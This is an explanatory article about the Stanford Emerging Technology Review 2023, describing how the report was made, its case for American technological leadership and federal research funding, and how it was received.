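# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023: the first report, its findings and its reception

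## What the report is and how it was made

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023* is a report of about 150 pages on ten fields of technology, from artificial intelligence (AI) to sustainable energy. Stanford University published it in November 2023 as a primer for policymakers without technical training. It was the first in an annual series, and both the series and the project behind it are called the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR). Stanford's School of Engineering ran the project with the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning public policy research centre at the university. In the foreword, the project's leaders also count the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence as a partner, although they mention only the first two in the essay they published through the Hoover Institution on release day.

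In its launch announcement, the Hoover Institution said the report was for US government decision makers, industry leaders and "the attentive public". The foreword uses "policymaker" broadly, to include state and local officials, investors and company executives as well as legislators and federal officials. The report takes an American point of view throughout, and its stated aim is to help the United States seize the opportunities of new technology and limit its risks.

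### Origin

The project grew out of a question senior US officials asked when they visited the campus in 2022: "What do we need to know about emerging technologies at Stanford?" According to the foreword, "No one person had a good answer", so the organisers gathered leading scholars from several fields for a day of briefings. The day went well, but officials would need more than a single event. The organisers also found that the university lacked a clear picture of its own expertise and that many of its leading scientists and engineers did not know one another.

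Press reports describe an earlier stage of the project. *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (Stanford Daily, 2022) reports that Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, announced the project in late November 2022 at a reception after Tech Track II, a Hoover symposium meant to bring the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley closer together. The article traces the idea to previous symposiums and to a working group on technology, economics and governance. Rice said she brought in the engineers because Hoover knew how to move ideas into the policy world but could not tell anyone what was going on in nanotechnology. *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (Axios, 2023) reports that she recruited professors in person, first at a series of lunches and then at a dinner in her house. The officials' question therefore seems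 to have reached people who were already working on the problem, several of them with close ties to the defence establishment.

### The people and their work

Four co-chairs led the project. Rice had been secretary of state and national security adviser. John B. Taylor, an economist at Hoover, had been a Treasury undersecretary. Jennifer Widom, a computer scientist, was dean of the School of Engineering. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Hoover, specialises in intelligence and national security. Herbert S. Lin, who trained as a physicist and works on technology and security policy, directed the project and edited the report. Four of these five held posts at Hoover, so the policy side ran the overall project, while scientists and engineers led the work on each field.

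In general, a tenured professor lectured on each field at a SETR seminar and led the review of it. Eighteen postdoctoral fellows and eleven undergraduate research assistants spent about a year interviewing faculty members, doing research and drafting background material. They held seventy-five interviews across thirty departments, asking about recent developments, barriers, bottlenecks, needs, opportunities and implications. The Stanford Daily reported in *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023) that seventy-five faculty members took part, from five of Stanford's seven schools and eleven of its fifteen independent institutes.

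The table lists the ten fields in the report's order and under its names. For each field, it gives the professor whose speciality fits and the number of postdoctoral fellows listed.

| Field | Professor | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Fei-Fei Li | 0 |
| Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology | Drew Endy | 5 |
| Cryptography | Dan Boneh | 1 |
| Materials Science | Zhenan Bao | 2 |
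| Neuroscience | Kang Shen | 1 |
| Nuclear Technologies | Siegfried Glenzer | 1 |
| Robotics | Allison Okamura | 1 |
| Semiconductors | Mark Horowitz | 3 |
| Space | Simone D'Amico | 3 |
| Sustainable Energy Technologies | Yi Cui | 1 |

Biotechnology had five fellows, while half of the fields had only one. AI had none, although it received the most public attention of any field in 2023, and readers cannot tell who did the interviewing and drafting for that chapter.

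### The advisers and the money

The project had a ten-member advisory board in addition to its working team. Three members came from government: Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense and, before that, director of central intelligence; Susan Gordon, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence; and Jerry McNerney, who had just left Congress. Three came from Stanford: Steven Chu, a physicist and former energy secretary; Lloyd Minor, the dean of medicine; and John Hennessy, a former president of the university who also chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company. The other four came from business: Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Thomas Siebel, who runs the software company C3 AI; Mary Meeker, a technology investor; and Peter Scher, vice chairman of the bank JPMorgan Chase.

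Some of these advisers had a direct interest in the industries the report covers. The AI chapter, for instance, names Google among the few companies able to build the largest models. That interest would matter a good deal if the board had shaped the chapters, but it seems not to have done so. In the acknowledgments to Stanford University's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026), the co-chairs thank the board for advice on dealing with policymakers and credit the chapters to faculty members and fellows.

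Neither the foreword nor the list of contributors names a sponsor. According to the Hoover Institution's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), gifts and endowment payouts make up 97 percent of Hoover's annual operating budget. In the year to August 2024, its operating revenue was $118.3 million, including about $67 million in gifts for current spending. Private donors therefore probably covered Hoover's share of the cost, but the accounts have no separate line for SETR and do not cover whatever the School of Engineering contributed. Siebel, one of SETR's advisers, also sat on Hoover's Board of Overseers, a body of its supporters, and one of Hoover's senior fellowships is named after him. These ties show an overlap between SETR's advisers and Hoover's supporters, but they are not evidence that he paid for the report.

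By 2024 three of the scientists, Endy, D'Amico and Okamura, also held fellowships in a new Hoover programme for scientists who study the policy implications of frontier technologies.

### How the ten fields were chosen

The report gives three overlapping but different explanations for its choice of ten technologies. In the foreword, the co-chairs write that they wanted to begin with areas of deep expertise at Stanford and with technologies widely regarded as essential to American prosperity, democratic values and security. The executive summary adds that the ten cover many of the "critical and emerging technologies" that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and other government departments had identified the year before. The introduction also cites lists from companies, universities and think tanks, and conversations with colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere.

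These criteria are not a scoring rule, and a technology on every government list could still be left out if Stanford had little to offer on it. The report does not discuss the candidates that the organisers rejected. The chapters run in alphabetical order because the organisers do not claim that any of the ten technologies matters more than another. They also concede that other people would divide the fields differently. Quantum computing, for example, is covered in the semiconductor chapter, while nuclear power has a chapter separate from sustainable energy. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* added a chapter on lasers and no longer has a separate one on nuclear technologies.

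### How the report is built

Each technology chapter begins with three key takeaways, followed by three parts. The overview explains the field's basic concepts and subfields. "Key developments" covers recent advances that matter for policy. "Over the horizon" covers the field's potential impact, the obstacles to putting inventions to use, and legal and regulatory questions.

The AI chapter illustrates this plan. Its overview defines the term, divides the field into areas such as computer vision and machine learning, and explains why data and computing power matter. It cites reports that training GPT-4, the model then behind the chatbot ChatGPT, took about 25,000 specialised chips at $10,000 each, running for a hundred days. The chips alone would have cost $250 million, and the authors estimate the total hardware cost at a few hundred million dollars or more. The key developments include large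 language models (systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text), AI-assisted scientific discovery and the dispute over whether AI threatens human survival. The "Over the horizon" section describes possible benefits, such as monitoring patients for falls, and nine known weaknesses. One is that small changes to an input can fool a model: after researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The chapter also covers the US military's slow adoption of AI, which the authors blame on a procurement system built to avoid risk, and policy questions such as the future of work.

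Other chapters vary the plan to suit their subjects. The nuclear chapter follows the whole sequence twice, once for fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that powers existing reactors, and once for fusion, the joining of nuclei, which is not yet used to generate power. The neuroscience chapter has no separate part on obstacles to implementation.

The last two chapters cover the fields together. Chapter 11 sets out twelve common themes, and Chapter 12 sorts the same material by policy area: economic growth, national security, environmental and energy sustainability, health and medicine, and civil society. A health official can therefore find the relevant parts of robotics or materials science without first knowing which technologies to look up. The arrangement also suits the organisers' belief in "convergence", meaning that new technologies increasingly combine and speed each other up.

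### The limits the authors set

The executive summary describes the report as an introductory course that "intentionally skews toward breadth". The report covers ten fields in 150 pages, with room for about ten pages on each, so specialists will learn little from the chapter on their own subject. The authors also tried to balance recent news with lasting knowledge, and to give due weight to economic and political factors as well as technical ones. As an example, they write that Gutenberg invented the printing press in 1452, but newspapers succeeded only 150 years or more later, when Dutch printers made them profitable by using less paper.

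The co-chairs deliberately left out policy recommendations. The report offers "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford". Faculty members who took part may disagree with parts of it, and their departmental colleagues might have chosen other developments as the important ones. The co-chairs still call the report the "best collective judgment" on the ten fields. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, they used the phrase "an informed judgment" instead, which is closer to what the method can produce.

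### What seventy-five interviews can support

Interviews with working scientists can reveal things that a literature search would miss. Researchers know which approaches looked promising and then failed, and much of that is never published. The 2026 edition makes this point about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. The 2023 chapter on materials science finds that a material that has passed thorough laboratory tests may be too mature for a basic research grant, because the science is already understood, but not mature enough for a company to take on. This finding looks like it came from such interviews, since someone who has tried to fund this kind of work would know it.

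The interviews are weak evidence of how widely experts hold a view. The report refers to "substantial debate among AI experts" over long-term danger to humanity. It states that "many believe" small modular reactors are the most promising way forward for nuclear power, while "some nuclear experts" object that they leave the waste problem unsolved. It gives no survey counts and attaches no confidence levels to its judgments. Seventy-five interviews over ten fields come to seven or eight per field, which is probably enough to collect the main considerations but too few to estimate the balance of opinion even within Stanford. Because the report's forecasts don't include probabilities, nobody can later score them.

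The report cites published sources for figures such as the estimates of GPT-4's training cost, so a reader can check them without trusting the professors. Its judgments about what counts as a key development, or as the main obstacle in a field, depend far more on the reputation of the people involved.

All the interviewees worked at Stanford, and the interviewers asked them what their fields needed. Scientists have an obvious interest in saying that their fields need more research money, and the co-chairs go on to argue that universities need more of it from the federal government. The co-chairs may well be right, but the interviews can only show that Stanford's researchers see a shortage. Evidence that the shortage harms the country has to come from outside the university.

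## Its case for American leadership and public research funding

The foreword and chapter 11 of Stanford University's 2023 report make a case for keeping the United States ahead in technology, and for public spending on university research as the way to do it. Chapter 11 draws twelve crosscutting themes from the ten fields:

1. Innovation carries risks when it moves too fast and also when it moves too slowly.
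2. Ideas and human talent are central to science, and no country can manufacture them at will.
3. The US government is no longer the main driver of innovation or the main funder of research and development (R&D).
4. Access to new technologies is spreading worldwide.
5. Advances in one technology increasingly help others.
6. The path from research to a useful product is often not a straight line.
7. Democracies and autocracies both innovate, with different strengths.
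8. Progress often comes in bursts that even leading researchers fail to predict.
9. Economics and public acceptance often decide whether a technology succeeds.
10. American universities play a pivotal role in innovation, and that role is at risk.
11. Innovation needs long-term government R&D with steady priorities.
12. Cybersecurity is a lasting concern for research in every field.

Several of these themes form an argument. Leadership in technology brings a country security and prosperity, and it depends on new ideas and therefore on talented people. Companies must earn a return for their investors, so they mostly fund research that will lead to a product fairly soon. Only the federal government can pay on a large scale for risky basic research, which seeks understanding with no particular application in mind. Federal support has fallen as a share of the economy, so American leadership is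 in danger. All of these steps are in the text, though the co-chairs never present them in this order, and some have much better evidence than others.

### How far ahead the country is

In 2019 the United States accounted for 27 percent of the world's R&D spending and China for 22 percent, followed by Japan with 7 percent. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023* takes these figures from the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. China has since caught up. The board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts 2024 spending at $1.028 trillion for China and $1.009 trillion for the United States, after adjustment for price differences between countries. That gives China 30 percent of the world total and the United States 29 percent, though later revisions could reverse such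 a small gap.

Most of the change comes from China's growth. The American share was 69 percent in 1960, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), published by the Washington think tank ITIF. It fell to 39 percent by 2000 and 31 percent by 2010, and has hardly moved since. China's R&D spending has grown by more than 12 percent a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate. Larger federal budgets would have narrowed that difference but could hardly have closed it.

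Patents show a similar pattern. China drew level with the United States around 2015 and had passed it by 2018. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says that Chinese patents may have been of lower quality in the past but that the trend is clear. Newer data support both points. The National Science Board reports that inventors in China received the most international patents in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, quantum information and nuclear technologies in 2024. In 2021, the latest year available, American patents were still more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent in many of these fields, but the proportion of American patents in that top group had fallen since 2010 in all of them except biotechnology.

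The co-chairs argue that American leadership keeps science open and that it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead. Chapter 11 compares the two systems more carefully. Researchers in a democracy can choose their own questions and fail without fear of persecution, which helps them explore. An authoritarian government can direct money and attention at a problem for years without worrying about profit or elections, which helps it exploit discoveries, including those made in other countries.

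The chapter gives no data for this contrast, and China's recent record fits it only partly. In 2022, 1.3 percent of Chinese scientific papers were among the world's most cited 1 percent, against 1.7 percent of American papers. The Chinese figure has risen every year since 2006 and now equals the European Union's. Citations are a rough measure, but they suggest that China has become good at exploration too.

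### Leadership without monopolies

The case for leadership is in tension with the fourth theme. In its introduction, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review concedes that the advantages a country gains from science and technology are "transient in the long run". Chapter 11 goes further, under the heading "Winning isn't winning anymore". The atomic bomb and the moon landing brought gains that lasted for decades, but the Review expects constant competition from now on. It argues that export controls can only delay the spread of a technology, and that governments often fail to use the extra time. It allows for exceptions, such as very new technologies and those that depend on scarce minerals or large factories.

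The two positions are compatible if leadership means repeatedly being the first to make new advances. A country that does so always has some advantage, even though no single advantage lasts. But this creates a difficulty for the funding argument. University research is almost always open, which The Stanford Emerging Technology Review praises, so rivals such as China can also use the discoveries that American taxpayers fund.

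The best reply is in a different part of the chapter, where Stanford faculty members told the interviewers that they learn things from meeting foreign colleagues that they could not learn from those colleagues' papers. If much of the value of research stays with the people who did it, the country where they train and work keeps more of the benefit, and the argument for leadership depends heavily on talent.

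That advantage may not last either. The 2026 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review cites a 2025 Hoover study of the leading researchers behind the breakthrough model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. More than half of them had received all their education and training in China.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also briefly makes a simpler argument for public research, that it can be worth its cost even when other countries share the benefits. The United States gained from the worldwide spread of the internet and GPS.

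### Talent from abroad

American school students' test scores in science and mathematics have declined, so the authors put much of their hope in immigration. They cite a 2010 study by the economists Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle, which found that immigrant college graduates receive patents at twice the rate of native-born Americans. Part of the reason is that more of the immigrants studied science and engineering. A Harvard Business School working paper gives more direct evidence about policy, finding that patenting rose significantly in countries that made migration easier and fell in those that discouraged it.

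Other countries compete for the same people. Canada recruited nearly forty thousand foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017 and 2021. In June 2023 it opened a programme for technology workers in the United States on H-1B visas, the temporary visas many American technology companies rely on. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls a better route to permanent residence for foreign PhD students "crucial". It accepts that foreign theft of American research is a real problem, but favours narrow restrictions because blanket ones would cut off useful contact.

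Later figures from the National Science Board show how heavily the United States relies on scientists from abroad. In 2023, 46 percent of the scientists and engineers with doctorates working in the country were born elsewhere. Students on temporary visas earned 61 percent of the doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Across science and engineering, about three-quarters of doctoral graduates on temporary visas are still in the country five years later, and about two-thirds after ten. Because most stay, a fall in the number arriving is probably a bigger threat than departures after graduation. The number of students on temporary visas enrolled in science and engineering fell 9 percent from 2024 to 2025, mainly because the number of master's students fell 24 percent.

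### What happened to federal funding

The co-chairs' main statistic is that federal R&D funding has "plummeted" from 1.86 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. They took both figures from a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations report.

Federal spending on R&D rose by about 60 percent after inflation between 1964 and 2016, but its share of GDP fell by almost two-thirds, from 1.86 percent to 0.66 percent. The share fell because the economy grew faster, to more than four and a half times its 1964 size. GDP was $684.5 billion in 1964, which puts federal R&D spending at $12.7 billion, or about $78 billion in 2017 prices. In 2016 GDP was $18.8 trillion, which puts spending at $124 billion, or about $126 billion in 2017 prices. The GDP figures come from *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*, a table from the NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering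 Statistics (NCSES). NCSES has since revised the 2016 share to 0.63 percent, which reduces the real increase to 53 percent.

The starting year also affects the comparison. The share peaked in 1964, in a series that began in 1953, because the country was building the rockets and spacecraft for the Apollo moon landings. In 1953 it was 0.71 percent, not much more than in 2016.

The next table breaks down federally funded R&D by who carried it out, in billions of 2017 dollars. The figures come from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), and the percentages of GDP are calculated from the two NCSES sources.

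| Who did the work | 1964 | Share of GDP, 1964 | 2016 | Share of GDP, 2016 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 44.6 | 1.06% | 24.6 | 0.13% | 28.3 |
| Federal laboratories and centres | 26.2 | 0.62% | 51.7 | 0.27% | 63.7 |
| Universities | 6.1 | 0.15% | 35.3 | 0.18% | 45.6 |
| Others | 1.5 | 0.04% | 8.7 | 0.05% | 10.6 |
| Total | 78.4 | 1.86% | 120.3 | 0.63% | 148.2 |

About three-quarters of the fall in the share came from a decline in the work that the government paid companies to do. Federal money for university research grew almost sixfold, faster than the economy. The co-chairs nevertheless use the headline figure as evidence that universities are at risk.

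The case would have been stronger with figures from more recent years. Total federal R&D funding fell by 15 percent in real terms between 2009 and 2016, and the universities' part fell from $39.1 billion in 2011 to $34.4 billion in 2014. The share of GDP also has some value as a measure, because scientists' pay tends to rise with other incomes, so the same real sum pays for fewer of them as a country grows richer.

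The eleventh theme includes a separate complaint that "wild swings" in yearly funding are increasingly common and drive scientists out of a field. Chapter 11 gives no figures for this. In the decade to 2024, the largest annual changes in the federal total were a rise of about 8 percent in 2020 and a fall of about 5 percent in 2021, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. Funding for individual fields may have varied much more, but the totals do not show growing instability.

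### Who pays for research

Chapter 11 contradicts itself about the government's role in funding R&D. The third theme is that the government is no longer the main funder, but six pages later, the passage on universities describes the federal government as the largest supporter of R&D and the private sector as the second largest.

The first statement is correct for R&D as a whole. The federal government paid for 67 percent of American R&D in 1964 and 18 percent in 2022, while the share paid by business rose from 31 to 75 percent, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). Business has paid more than the government every year since 1980. Because business spending has grown so much, total R&D is now a larger share of GDP than it was in 1964.

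The second statement is true only of basic research. The National Science Board reports that the government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2024, with 40 percent of the total, while business funded 34 percent. In 2000, the government's share was 58 percent and that of business was 19 percent.

These numbers weaken the claim that companies fund only what will sell. Companies fund 34 percent of basic research, about $49 billion a year. But 99 percent of business R&D money stays within the business sector, where companies can keep the results to themselves. Universities get 55 percent of their research money from the federal government, 26 percent from their own funds and only 5 percent from companies. The co-chairs exaggerate a little when they call the government the "only funder" able to make large, risky investments in university science, but no other outside source provides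 nearly as much.

### Universities and the pull of industry

The co-chairs' examples show how long basic research can take to produce practical results. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 followed thirty years of university research, though they seemed to arrive suddenly. Mathematicians worked on number theory for decades before it became the foundation of modern cryptography. Researchers dropped perceptrons, an early attempt to model brain activity by computer, after about a decade, but the idea later led to deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

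The co-chairs also see AI as the field where universities are in the greatest danger. Over the period their chart covers, the share of new AI PhDs from American universities hired by industry rose from 21 percent to about 66 percent. The AI chapter describes the country as "eating its seed corn", since these people would otherwise train the next generation. The 2026 edition puts the share at more than 70 percent for 2022.

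Like the share of GDP, this share is not an absolute number, so it does not show how many people stayed in universities. Computer science doctorates rose by half between 2014 and 2024, so the number of new academics may not have fallen. But bachelor's degrees more than doubled over the same decade and master's degrees more than tripled, so universities probably do have too few teachers for the students they now attract.

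Academia's lack of computing power is a clearer problem. The 2026 edition compares Princeton University's plan to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million with Meta's plan to buy 350,000 of the same chips for an estimated $10 billion. Without such resources, academics cannot build the largest models, and they depend on the companies for access to study the risks.

In response, legislators from both parties proposed a bill in July 2023 to create a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the companies shared access to computing power, data and tools. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023 noted that the proposed funding was only a tenth to a fifth of what the private sector was willing to invest. A resource of that size could help academics test models for safety, but it would not let them compete with the companies to build new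 ones.

### A university arguing for university funding

Stanford has an interest in larger research budgets, but some evidence from outside the university supports the co-chairs' argument. National surveys confirm that companies and universities do different kinds of research. Basic research accounts for 63 percent of academic R&D spending, compared with 6 percent of business R&D spending. Inventors also draw on published science. The 326,000 patents that the US patent office granted in 2024 cited scientific articles about 642,000 times.

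*Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology*, by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, also links American leadership to public R&D. It puts more emphasis than the Stanford review on getting results from the money, because the federal deficit reached $1.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Chapter 11 of the Stanford review does not weigh research against other uses of public funds.

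None of this measures how much the country gains from an extra dollar of research. The National Science Board, which has its own interest in science budgets, admits returns are hard to assess because they may take many years to appear. It lists several economic studies of these returns, including some that examine changes in federal funding unrelated to the state of the economy. This helps separate the effects of research from the tendency of rich countries to spend more on it. Some of these studies were in print well before November 2023, but chapter 11 cites none of them.

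The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023 relies mainly on success stories chosen in hindsight. These stories cannot show how much other research led nowhere, or what companies would have discovered without public help. There is good evidence that federal money supports work that industry would mostly leave undone, but much weaker evidence that more federal money would keep the United States ahead of China.

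### The valley of death

Public money for research usually stops once engineers have shown that an invention works. The "valley of death" is the period from then until enough people buy the product to support a business. Many inventions fail during this period because they cost too much at first, although production costs tend to fall as a manufacturer gains experience. Engineers call this the learning curve.

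These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the report. Suppose a company can sell a new type of battery for $500. The first 1,000 batteries cost $1,000 each to make, and the cost falls by 20 percent every time total output doubles. The next 1,000 then cost $800 each, the next 2,000 cost $640 and the next 4,000 cost $512. By this stage the company has lost about $1.1 million. The next 8,000 batteries cost about $410 each, so the company makes a profit on each one. A loan or grant of $1.1 million would have covered the earlier losses, but without one the company would probably have closed while its product still looked like a failure.

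The review suggests that such bridge funding may help but is hard to get right, because weak products also lose money at first and their makers can blame the valley of death too. In the battery example, a rival whose costs will never fall below $600 looks much the same over the first 1,000 units. The review offers no test for telling the two apart.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes one new approach, the focused research organisation, which brings scientists and engineers together to build and test prototypes quickly. In March 2023, the nonprofit Convergent Research received $50 million in donations to start two such organisations. One of the donors was Eric Schmidt, a member of the review's advisory board.

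A company's failure can also affect national security. Chinese investors bought Atop Tech, a company whose software could design advanced microchips, after it went bankrupt in 2017. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments did not react, and Congress strengthened the committee's powers the following year.

### Funding since 2023

In 2024 federal R&D funding was 0.63 percent of GDP, the same share as in 2016. The estimated total, $148.2 billion, was the highest in real terms since the series began in 1953. The co-chairs still repeat the fall from 1.86 to 0.66 percent in the foreword to the 2026 edition, although the 0.66 percent figure was ten years old by then.

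In the rest of that foreword, the co-chairs discuss more recent events and are more worried. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was meant to greatly increase federal funding for basic research, but the government later scrapped the increases. Budget proposals at the time of writing called for further cuts to the NSF and to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The co-chairs warn that if universities stop driving innovation, "there is no plan B".

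Federal priorities have already shifted towards defence. In the 2025 fiscal year, R&D spending inside Defense Department facilities rose by 16 percent, while R&D spending inside civilian federal facilities fell by 14 percent, NCSES reported in September 2026. These figures do not include grants to universities. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 24 members of the NSF's National Science Board, according to the blog Naked Capitalism in its introduction to a reprint of Wagner's *China Surpasses US in Research Spending* (2026).

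The United States still spends more than China on basic research, but the co-chairs write that China's spending is rising six times as fast. They project that China will overtake the United States by the end of the decade. The projection extends the growth rates of 2012 to 2024 and leaves out the cuts proposed for fiscal year 2026, which would bring the date forward.

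## Its answer to policymakers' lack of technical knowledge, and its reception

In the foreword to Stanford University's 2023 report, the co-chairs make four observations, the first of which is about a gap between policy and technology. They write that government leaders too often lack the expertise to understand scientific developments, while technologists lack the policy expertise to build security and safety into their products from the start.

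### Scientists first

The co-chairs think policy experts with limited technical knowledge lead too much of the work on technology policy. SETR instead starts with scientists and engineers, who explain how a field works. Social scientists then help to put the explanation into plain language and add the policy implications, and the project later updates the result and teaches it. One of the co-chairs' examples of what a lay reader may get wrong is cryptocurrency, which is neither the most important issue in cryptography nor the same thing as blockchain, the record-keeping technology it uses.

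Teaching policymakers was partly an afterthought. Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, admits in the launch transcript (Hoover Institution, *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review*, 2023) that she did not know how Washington works. She had thought she could hand a member of Congress an excellent summary, and the member would read it that night and come back with questions. Former officials on the advisory board told the organisers otherwise. Amy Zegart summed up their advice as "One report does not a campaign make", and the organisers planned briefings in Washington, podcasts and seminars.

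The foreword gives no evidence of what officials know, but Senator Mark Warner offered some at the project's Washington launch. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had prompted the project with a question he asked on a visit to Stanford. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript, he said he had once asked the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence's office, the White House science office and the Commerce Department for their lists of priority technologies, and each had a different list. He also said that spending more time on AI had not brought him much closer to understanding it.

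But Warner gave a reason to doubt that ignorance is the main obstacle. Congress had passed none of the social media rules he considered obvious, such as requiring the same disclosures for political advertisements on Facebook as on television. Legislators could understand that proposal without knowing any machine learning. Warner knew the industry well, having co-founded the company that became the mobile phone network Nextel, and he still thought a comprehensive AI law was "a bridge way too far".

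The report also addresses only one side of the gap between policymakers and engineers, because it is written mainly for policymakers. Engineers may have learned more from helping to produce it than from reading it. Widom said faculty members had found new ways to explain their work to people outside their laboratories.

### Congress's own advisers

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972 and put it under a board divided equally between the two parties. The office studied technical questions for congressional committees and produced about 750 reports before a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. The foreword does not mention the office or its nearest successor, a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. That team took its present form in 2019 and publishes long technology assessments and two-page explainers.

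Both were set up to answer legislators' questions, and both have often laid out several policy options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. SETR's organisers choose their own subjects, partly based on Stanford's strengths, and do not set out such options. They also rely on the staff of one university, whereas the old office drew its advisory panels from universities, companies and interest groups. However, SETR offers officials direct contact with working scientists, and it serves the executive branch, state governments and business as well as Congress.

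### The rule against recommendations

The co-chairs made "no specific policy recommendations" because they thought Washington already had plenty of reports whose recommendations were forgotten or out of date, and they wanted to produce a reference work that would last. Leaving out recommendations probably also makes it easier for professors who disagree about policy to agree on a description of their field, and for politicians of both parties to praise the result. Each of the three Washington launches featured one Democratic and one Republican senator.

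The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023 gives both sides of the debates over whether technology companies should have to give the police access to encrypted messages, over weapons that could kill without a human decision, and over industrial policy, in which a government backs chosen industries.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023 is much less neutral where universities have a direct interest. Chapter 11 calls both a better route to permanent residence for foreign PhD students and steady, long-term government investment in research "crucial". The review also describes an "urgent need for clarification and reform" of export controls, because some researchers avoid foreign partners for fear that the rules might cover their basic research. It takes a side on another matter in chapter 12, which favours more domestic production of energy technology.

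The co-chairs could reply that none of this is "specific". The Review does not name a bill or a sum of money in these passages, although it does say who should get the better route to residence and when. Later descriptions of the project are too strong because they leave out the word "specific". In its launch announcement, the Hoover Institution said that the Review "refrains from offering policy recommendations". It also reported that Condoleezza Rice said at the 2026 launch that the report "is not about policy recommendations".

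SETR's speakers give advice even more plainly at its public events. At a Capitol Hill discussion in February 2025, excerpts of which SETR published, Zegart said that people in Washington always ask, "What's your ask?" Her answer was "how can we help?" Shortly afterwards Herbert Lin, the project's director, complained that "we kick them out" when foreign students get their PhDs, though most of them stay for years.

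A formal recommendation would have had to specify how many people should qualify for residence, what security checks they should face and what the change would cost. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review avoids these questions by presenting its advice as background.

### The launches and the press

The first launch took place at Stanford on 14 November 2023. Richard Saller, the university's president, recalled a Stanford magazine cover with the words "innovate incessantly" and said that "innovate thoughtfully" would have been better. The main guest, Marc Andreessen, was less cautious. He is a venture capitalist who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape, and he had just published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In conversation with Rice, he attacked the precautionary principle, which the Hoover Institution describes as the idea that society should delay or resist new technology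 when its effects are unknown or disputed.

Andreessen's main example was nuclear power. He said that President Nixon had called for a thousand new plants and then created the regulator that prevented them. He dated the plan to 1971, although Nixon announced Project Independence in November 1973, and he put the deadline at 1980, while Hoover's own account of the event gives 2000. The report is more balanced. It lists safety, weapons proliferation, cost and waste among the problems of nuclear fission, and its first crosscutting theme is that innovation can move too fast as well as too slowly.

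The Stanford Daily covered the launch on 8 December and asked another co-chair, the economist John Taylor, about the concern that universities are losing talent and influence to industry. Taylor did not immediately see a growing disconnect. "There's more connectivity than people realize," he said. His answer fits poorly with the foreword he had signed, in which the co-chairs describe academia as increasingly at risk and write that Stanford's surroundings often seem "a world apart" from Washington. Taylor was speaking from experience, since he had left Stanford four times for public policy jobs. But economists have an established route into government, so his career is poor evidence about engineers.

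Also in early December, the project's leaders spent a day with a handful of journalists. Axios reported that Fei-Fei Li's research group showed them a robot that cooked the Japanese dish sukiyaki, controlled by sensors on a person's head. The article noted that SETR would not make specific recommendations, but that Hoover, which it called "mainstream-conservative", clearly believed the United States and its allies should lead. Rice accepted that regulation has a role but warned against regulating too soon and against limits that adversaries would not adopt. Her position is closer to Andreessen's than to the even-handed first theme. The article is the fullest outside account of the project's early months, but it describes the day and does not assess the chapters.

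The Washington launch followed on Thursday 25 January 2024, at Hoover's office there. A Hoover Institution newsletter gives the date as 25 and 26 January, perhaps because it includes related meetings. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, called the report "an invaluable resource". Zegart had introduced him as a sponsor of the bill to create a national AI research resource and described the bill as very important.

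Warner was grateful for the list of ten technologies but asked, "is the list focusing or is it limiting?" He had wondered for six or seven years whether the government should have such a list, as China clearly did. He worried that a breakthrough could come tomorrow and leave a slow-moving government tied to an outdated list. SETR's organisers can reply that they revise their list, but they do so only when they publish a new edition.

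### Who uses it

Most of the evidence that the review was used comes from Stanford itself. According to the Hoover Institution's *New Senior Fellows*, Hoover presented the 2023 report on Capitol Hill and to intelligence, defence and national security agencies in January 2024. Hoover's account of the 2025 launch adds the State Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office to the list. Hoover also reported that by 2026 the project was helping to run multi-day courses for congressional staff.

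Busy staff members probably would not attend such courses if they found them useless, but these accounts cover only the meetings. They do not include how many people read the report, what the staff learned or whether any official made a different decision because of it. The rule against recommendations makes the report's influence harder to trace, because there are no proposals to compare with later laws.

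The 2023 report seems to have received no independent review that checks its chapters for accuracy, and no prominent citations in congressional or agency documents. The College Fix's *Stanford’s Hoover Institution launches new effort on ‘emerging technologies’ and policy* is a news item about the project's plans. LUMSA, an Italian university, includes the 2023 report in an online list of resources. UNDEF's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025*, a notice from Argentina's national defence university, recommends the second edition as a guide but notes that it takes the American point of view. The Italian and Argentine notices show that the reports have reached institutions abroad, but they do not test the reports' quality.

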